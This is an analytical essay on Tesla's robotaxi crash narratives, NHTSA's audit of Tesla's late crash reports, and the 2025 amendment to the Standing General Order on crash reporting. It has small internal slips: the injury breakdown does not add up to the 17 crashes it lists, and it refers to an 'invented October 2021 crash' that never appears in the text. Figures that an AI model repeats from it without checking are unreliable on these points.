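Tesla's treatment of its robotaxi reports is evidence against a simple charge of selective disclosure. For most of a year it withheld every ADS narrative, while Waymo, Zoox and the other operators published theirs. In May 2026 it filed new versions of all its older reports without the confidentiality claims. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* summarises each of them. The crashes happened in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026, all in Model Ys with a safety monitor on board. By the accounts Tesla gave, they fall into these groups:

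| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla while it was stopped or moving at 6 mph or less | 8 |
| The ADS drove into a fixed or parked object | 5 |
| A remote operator drove the car into an object | 2 |
| A dog ran into the car, or a punctured tyre touched a kerb | 2 |

Thirteen crashes caused only property damage, and two caused minor injuries. The one crash that led to medical treatment happened when an SUV hit the back of a Tesla moving forward at 2 mph in a turning lane. Electrek had criticised the secrecy but suspected that many of the crashes were not Tesla's fault, and it acknowledged that the narratives supported that suspicion.

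Some of the narratives were embarrassing for Tesla. Cars driven by the ADS hit a metal chain, a trailer hitch, an electrical pole, a kerb and a parked tow truck, all at low speed. Twice, a safety monitor asked for help and a remote operator took over and crashed. In July 2025 the operator drove up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, which caused the other minor injury, and in January 2026 an operator hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. The redacted version of the July report showed that a car with an ADS had struck a fixed object, so anyone who saw only that version would naturally have blamed the software.

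The release of the robotaxi narratives weakens Tesla's case for withholding entire Level 2 narratives. The robotaxi accounts are a few sentences long and describe movements, road layouts and impacts without revealing how the software works. Tesla could presumably write Level 2 narratives the same way. Existing ones may contain more technical detail because Tesla expected only NHTSA to read them, but Tesla can bracket confidential details instead of withholding the whole narrative.

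Tesla has continued to publish ADS narratives. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from September 2026, in which a robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger later claimed to have sought medical care. The Level 2 narratives were still secret in October.

### Crashes reported months late

NHTSA opened audit query AQ25002, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, on 19 August 2025. An audit query checks whether a company has met its legal duties, not whether its cars have a defect. The agency had noticed that Tesla submitted numerous reports "several months or more" after the crashes. At the time, the order required companies to first report a serious crash within one or five days of receiving notice of it.

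In its letter of 25 September, NHTSA listed 123 potentially delayed reports, about one in twenty of those Tesla had filed by then. Many have consecutive numbers, which suggests that Tesla filed them in batches. The agency asked when Tesla had first received notice of each crash and why the report had taken so long. Tesla had given "Internal Data Process Review" as its source for some of the reports, and NHTSA asked what that meant and when the first employee had learned of the crash.

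Tesla's explanation is public only as NHTSA relays it in the letters. According to NHTSA, Tesla said that some of the data sources it used to find reportable crashes had not identified them as intended, and that it began reviewing older data once it recognised this. Tesla also said that communication modules in some cars may have malfunctioned, separately from any crash damage.

These two faults could have different legal consequences, because the reporting deadline runs from when Tesla has notice of a crash, not from the crash itself. If a faulty module sent no data, Tesla may not have known about the crash, and a report filed months later could have been on time. If the data reached Tesla but its software failed to flag the crash, NHTSA could argue that the company had notice from the day the data arrived. The order's definition of notice does not require an employee to have read the information.

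NHTSA had also received information alleging that customers had told Tesla about crashes with Autopilot or Full Self-Driving on, and that Tesla might not have reported them. In its September letter, NHTSA demanded a list of every such unreported crash since August 2021, with the owner's details, the car's software and any lawsuit. NHTSA's revised *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), sent on 10 October, dropped that demand and instead asked Tesla to explain how it handles complaints and lawsuits, particularly when its own data do not corroborate them, and to name any data sources for which its reporting might still be incomplete.

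In the revised letter, NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people. *The Independent* had reported in September that Tesla blamed a drunk driver. If somebody had alleged that the system was on, Tesla would have had to report the crash even if it believed the driver was to blame. In May 2026 NHTSA declined to require independent verification of companies' reports. It checks police reports, press coverage and consumer complaints to find unreported crashes.

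The revised letter moved the deadline for Tesla's answers from 6 to 21 November 2025. Tesla sent an initial response on the new deadline, with the request for confidentiality that mentions "nefarious actors", and asked NHTSA to keep the marked material secret "in perpetuity". In the autumn of 2026, Electrek still described Tesla as under investigation over its crash reporting.

NHTSA's action against Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, gives some idea of what a penalty might look like. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her as it pulled over. Cruise reported the crash but left out the dragging. In September 2024, under a consent order with NHTSA, it agreed to pay $1.5 million, roughly 1% of the legal maximum, and to submit a plan to improve its reporting. The sum is only a loose guide for Tesla,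 because Cruise withheld a crucial fact about one crash, while NHTSA's questions to Tesla mainly concern late reports of more than a hundred crashes. An omission like Cruise's would also be harder for outsiders to spot in Tesla's Level 2 reports, because they cannot read the narratives.

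## How the reporting rules were loosened in 2025

NHTSA relaxed the General Order in April 2025 but kept it in force, although a Trump transition team had recommended dropping it. Since 16 June 2025, companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because a vehicle was towed away, and they have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes.

### The push to drop the requirement

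The recommendation to scrap the order became public in December 2024, when Reuters described a document its journalists had seen (Renshaw, Levy and Kirkham, 2024, *Trump team wants to scrap car-crash reporting rule that Tesla opposes*). The document came from a group drawing up a 100-day strategy for car policy. The group called the order a mandate for "excessive" data collection and also wanted to "liberalize" the regulation of self-driving vehicles.

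Tesla objected mainly to how NHTSA presented the crash data. Two people familiar with its executives' thinking told Reuters that Tesla despised the requirement and believed the presentation misled consumers about its cars. Other carmakers complained about the workload. Within months of the first order, their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021), which represents most large carmakers but not Tesla, had called the one-day deadline "overly stringent." It proposed five days and pointed out that a single five-day report would make the ten-day update unnecessary. NHTSA eventually adopted the five-day deadline and dropped the ten-day update.

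NHTSA defended the programme in December 2024, telling Reuters that the reports had influenced ten investigations into six companies and nine recalls by four companies. Ann Carlson, who signed the original order as NHTSA's chief counsel, told NPR that without it the agency would have no way to see how this technology performs on the road.

Much of the worry concerned Elon Musk. He had spent more than a quarter of a billion dollars helping to elect Donald Trump, who then chose him to co-lead a new body advising on cuts to federal staff and regulations. Musk had said he would use such a post to push for federal approval of autonomous vehicles, which is separate from crash reporting. The closest link to the order comes from one unnamed source, who told Reuters that Tesla executives had discussed with Musk the need to push to abolish the order and had concluded that this would take a change of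 administration.

Reuters could not determine whether Musk had any part in the recommendation, and neither he nor Tesla responded to its questions. In an updated version of the article, republished by Carrier Management, the Trump adviser Jason Miller attributed the recommendations to "outsiders who have no role in charting administration policy."

Musk had a motive and access to the president-elect, but his influence on the order is an inference, and the outcome does not fit it especially well. NHTSA kept the Level 2 reports that Tesla objected to and made several changes that Tesla's competitors had requested. Peter Simshauser, the chief counsel who signed the 2025 amendment, appears in NHTSA's 2023 list of reporting entities as general counsel of Motional, a robotaxi developer. That is a more direct link to a regulated company than anyone has documented for Tesla, though it does not show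 that Motional shaped the amendment.

### Three versions of the order

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced the amendment on 24 April 2025. Mayer Brown's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2025) describes it as one of the first two actions under a policy meant to keep roads safe, remove "unnecessary regulatory barriers" and help companies put self-driving vehicles into commercial service. The other action expanded a programme of exemptions for autonomous vehicles that do not fully meet federal safety standards, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025).

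NHTSA had already relaxed the order once. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) describes the second amendment, in force from 15 May 2023, as a response to industry concerns. The amendment gave companies five days to report crashes whose only qualifying outcome was an air bag deployment or a tow-away. It also tightened the order by counting a system as engaged even if the driver had tried to switch it on and the car had blocked the attempt. The 2025 version keeps that definition.

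The table compares the 2021 and 2023 orders with NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). The 2021 column also covers the August 2021 amendment, which made no substantive changes.

| Rule | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes that make a Level 2 crash reportable | Death, hospital treatment, air bag deployment, tow-away, or involvement of a vulnerable road user | Same as 2021 | Death, hospital treatment, air bag deployment, or a vehicle striking a vulnerable road user |
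| Outcomes that put an ADS crash on the fast track | Same as for Level 2 | Same as for Level 2 | Same as for Level 2, plus tow-away |
| Other ADS crashes, due the following month | All | All | Property damage above $1,000, or less if the ADS vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle |
| First report of a fast-track crash | 1 day | 1 day, or 5 if the only outcome was an air bag deployment or tow-away | 5 days |
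| Updates | Day 10, then the following month if there is material news | Day 10 for one-day reports, then as in 2021 | The following month, for fast-track crashes only, if there is material news in one of nine fields |
| Two companies know of the same crash | Both report | Both report | One reports, unless the other has materially different information |
| A month with no news | Company files an empty report | Company files an empty report | No report |

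In the invented October 2021 crash, in which a Model Y hit a van, Tesla received notice on the 8th. Under the 2025 rules, its first report would have been due on the 13th instead of the 9th, and it would not have had to file an update on the tenth day. It would still have had to report by 15 November that the lawyer alleged a hospital visit, because the highest alleged injury is one of the nine fields.

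The 2025 change also narrowed when a crash counts as involving a "vulnerable road user." Under the older versions, a cyclist counted as involved if she had allegedly influenced how any of the vehicles moved. If a Tesla on Autopilot swerved around her and scraped a parked car, Tesla had to report it. Now Tesla has to report such a crash only if a vehicle strikes her or the crash qualifies for another reason.

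For robotaxis, the $1,000 threshold mostly removes small bumps by other drivers from the reports. If someone backs into a stationary robotaxi and cracks a plastic panel, the operator does not have to report it as long as it reasonably expects the damage to cost no more than $1,000. The operator must still report even a scratch if the robotaxi backs into the other car. Crashes in which the ADS vehicle hit something therefore make up a larger share of the reports than before.

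All 17 of the Tesla robotaxi crashes described earlier happened after the change, so Tesla's ADS crashes were all reported under the same rules, while Waymo's record spans both sets. Tesla's robotaxi crashes are not directly comparable with Waymo's from 2023 or 2024, because Waymo's reports from those years were supposed to include every crash, however minor, and the later rules left some crashes out.

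### The break in Tesla's Level 2 counts

If a Model 3 on Autopilot hits a guardrail and is towed away with a broken wheel, but no air bag deploys and the driver is unhurt, Tesla no longer has to report the crash. Before 16 June 2025, it had to do so within five days of learning of it. It would still have to report the same crash if the car were a robotaxi.

It is unclear how many of Tesla's older reports depended on the tow-away rule, and NHTSA's data page gives no count. An analyst could estimate the number from the archived reports by counting the crashes with no air bag deployment, no alleged hospital visit and no vulnerable road user. The estimate would be rough because Tesla seldom reports injury severity.

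The change may have eliminated a modest number of Tesla's reports. Tesla's telematics largely miss crashes that set off no air bag or similar device, so the company probably never learned of many crashes that ended only in a tow. Some reports will still have been lost, such as those of crashes where a seat-belt pretensioner fired but the air bags did not.

Tesla's count rose 74%, from 476 crashes in the first half of 2025 to 826 in the first half of 2026. The rule change cannot explain this growth, since a narrower rule should lower the count. Excluding even a modest number of crashes would make the increase look smaller than it was. If, hypothetically, a tenth of the earlier crashes had been reportable only because a vehicle was towed, the comparable starting point would be about 428 and the increase 93%.

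Tesla's share of all Level 2 reports may have changed too. A maker that relies on customers to call may hear about a towed car almost as readily as about one with a deployed air bag. Such makers could have lost a larger fraction of their reports than Tesla did, which would raise Tesla's share even if crashes did not change.

NHTSA also changed how it sorts crashes. Its charts used to group them by the system the reporting company said the car had, and now group them by the system that was engaged. Companies had sometimes confused the two categories, and NHTSA is still working with them on corrections. If a company did not report the type of system, the crash goes into a third file, which the charts leave out. The main download now starts at 16 June 2025, and the previous four years of reports are in an archive.

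The simplest remedy is to count only outcomes that every version of the order covers, such as deaths or air bag deployments. Motorhead's comparison of air bag crashes in 2025 and 2026 is therefore sounder on this point than a comparison of totals, whatever its other problems. But this method excludes less severe crashes, including the tow-away crashes that would have been closest to the federal sample of towed vehicles that Tesla uses as its benchmark for ordinary driving.

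The amendment did not excuse earlier failures to report. NHTSA reserved the right to enforce the order's older versions, which matters for its audit query into Tesla's late reports.

### NHTSA's reasons and the objections

NHTSA explains the five-day deadline most fully in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, submitted to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The one-day rule forced companies to keep staff on call on weekends and holidays, while the agency's own follow-up often began several days later. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly after an especially noteworthy crash. Duplicate reports added little and sometimes confused investigators, who could not immediately tell that two reports described the same crash.

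These are good reasons, and investigators probably lost little when companies stopped filing empty monthly reports. The case for dropping Level 2 tow-aways is weaker. NHTSA says that it kept the kinds of report that had most informed its safety reviews, and that ADS vehicles warrant closer oversight because they have more control over the driving. It does not say how often tow-away reports had led to anything. In its May 2026 reply to public comments, NHTSA argued that "fender bender" incidents are less likely to yield useful information, but it was defending the threshold for minor ADS crashes, and crashes that leave a car unable to drive away are often more serious than that.

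The agency estimates that reporting now takes 19,208 hours a year, down 39% from 31,319. Only 5,639 of the hours saved come from types of paperwork it abolished. The rest come from lighter rules, more experienced staff and better estimates. These figures are rough. The supporting statement elsewhere gives the decrease as 30,220.5 hours, which doesn't match the two totals, and it allows two hours for a report in its tables but 30 minutes in the notice printed on the form.

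If NHTSA's estimates are right, the remaining reporting burden is small. The agency puts the industry's labour cost at about $2.4 million a year. If Tesla files 85% of the 3,704 Level 2 reports the agency expects each year, it spends about 6,300 hours on them, roughly the work of three full-time employees, at a cost of about $800,000. NHTSA's staff spend about 6,600 hours reading the reports from all companies. It is reasonable to cut duplicate forms for savings of this size, but they are a weak reason to give up information about crashes.

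Safety groups had feared worse changes. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), Consumer Reports welcomed the order's survival but called the amendment "a major missed opportunity." It objected to the tow-away exemption, but its larger complaint was that many companies had "drastically underreported" crashes and that nothing in the new version would make them report more. The amendment does not address manufacturers whose cars send back little data.

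Most of the fourteen comments that NHTSA received in the spring of 2026 supported keeping the order for another three years, and most also asked for changes. An association of state motor vehicle administrators joined the insurers' institute and the two state transportation departments in raising issues with the reporting requirements. NHTSA's reply seldom identifies who made which request, but it rejected nearly all of them:

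| Request | NHTSA's reply in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stop collecting Level 2 reports | Refused: they have informed numerous investigations |
| Collect near misses | Refused: too much extra work |
| Collect minor crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary ADS vehicle | Refused: the severe ones are still reportable, and complaints and press reports cover others |
| Collect traffic-signal timing and congestion data | Refused: companies can put relevant details in the narrative |
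| Allow five business days | Refused: companies can file early |
| Make the database easier to use for research | Will consider it |

NHTSA also declined to collect mileage. Its suggestion about signal timing is of little use to a state road engineer when the crash involves a privately owned Tesla, because Tesla withholds the crash narrative. The agency hopes a consistent federal requirement will replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state reporting laws, which gives the states an interest in what the federal data leaves out.

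NHTSA said it kept the 30-second window partly because a significant change could make it harder to compare trends with those under earlier versions of the order. The same objection applied to dropping tow-aways, which the amendment did.

### How long the order will last

The 2021 order was due to run for three years, and the 2023 and 2025 amendments each started a new three-year period. Without the 2025 amendment, the reporting requirement would have expired in April 2026. It now runs until 24 April 2028 unless NHTSA replaces or withdraws it.

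The order also needs approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires a federal agency to get OMB's permission before collecting information of this kind from the public. Nobody has to respond to a collection that lacks a valid control number. OMB last approved the General Order's reports on 6 March 2023, for three years. In a notice of 4 March 2026, NHTSA called the approval current and asked for an extension. By 26 May it was asking for the "reinstatement" of a "previously approved" collection, which suggests that the approval had lapsed in the meantime, although the supporting statement still describes it as current.

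A company facing a penalty for failing to report a crash during such a gap might use the lapse as a defence. It is uncertain whether this would work, because the order itself remained in force. The final round of public comment on the request ran for 30 days from 26 May. Tesla kept reporting, and its new reports were still appearing in NHTSA's releases in the autumn.

The planned permanent rule, listed in the federal regulatory agenda as RIN 2127-AM63, would turn the order into a regulation with no three-year limit. Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* reported that the agency meant to publish a proposal that November, which must mean November 2025 or earlier because the order was then still due to expire in April 2026. In May 2026 NHTSA was still only planning the rule. The agency rewrote the order in 2025 by issuing a new version,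 but to change a regulation it would normally have to publish a proposal and consider comments first.
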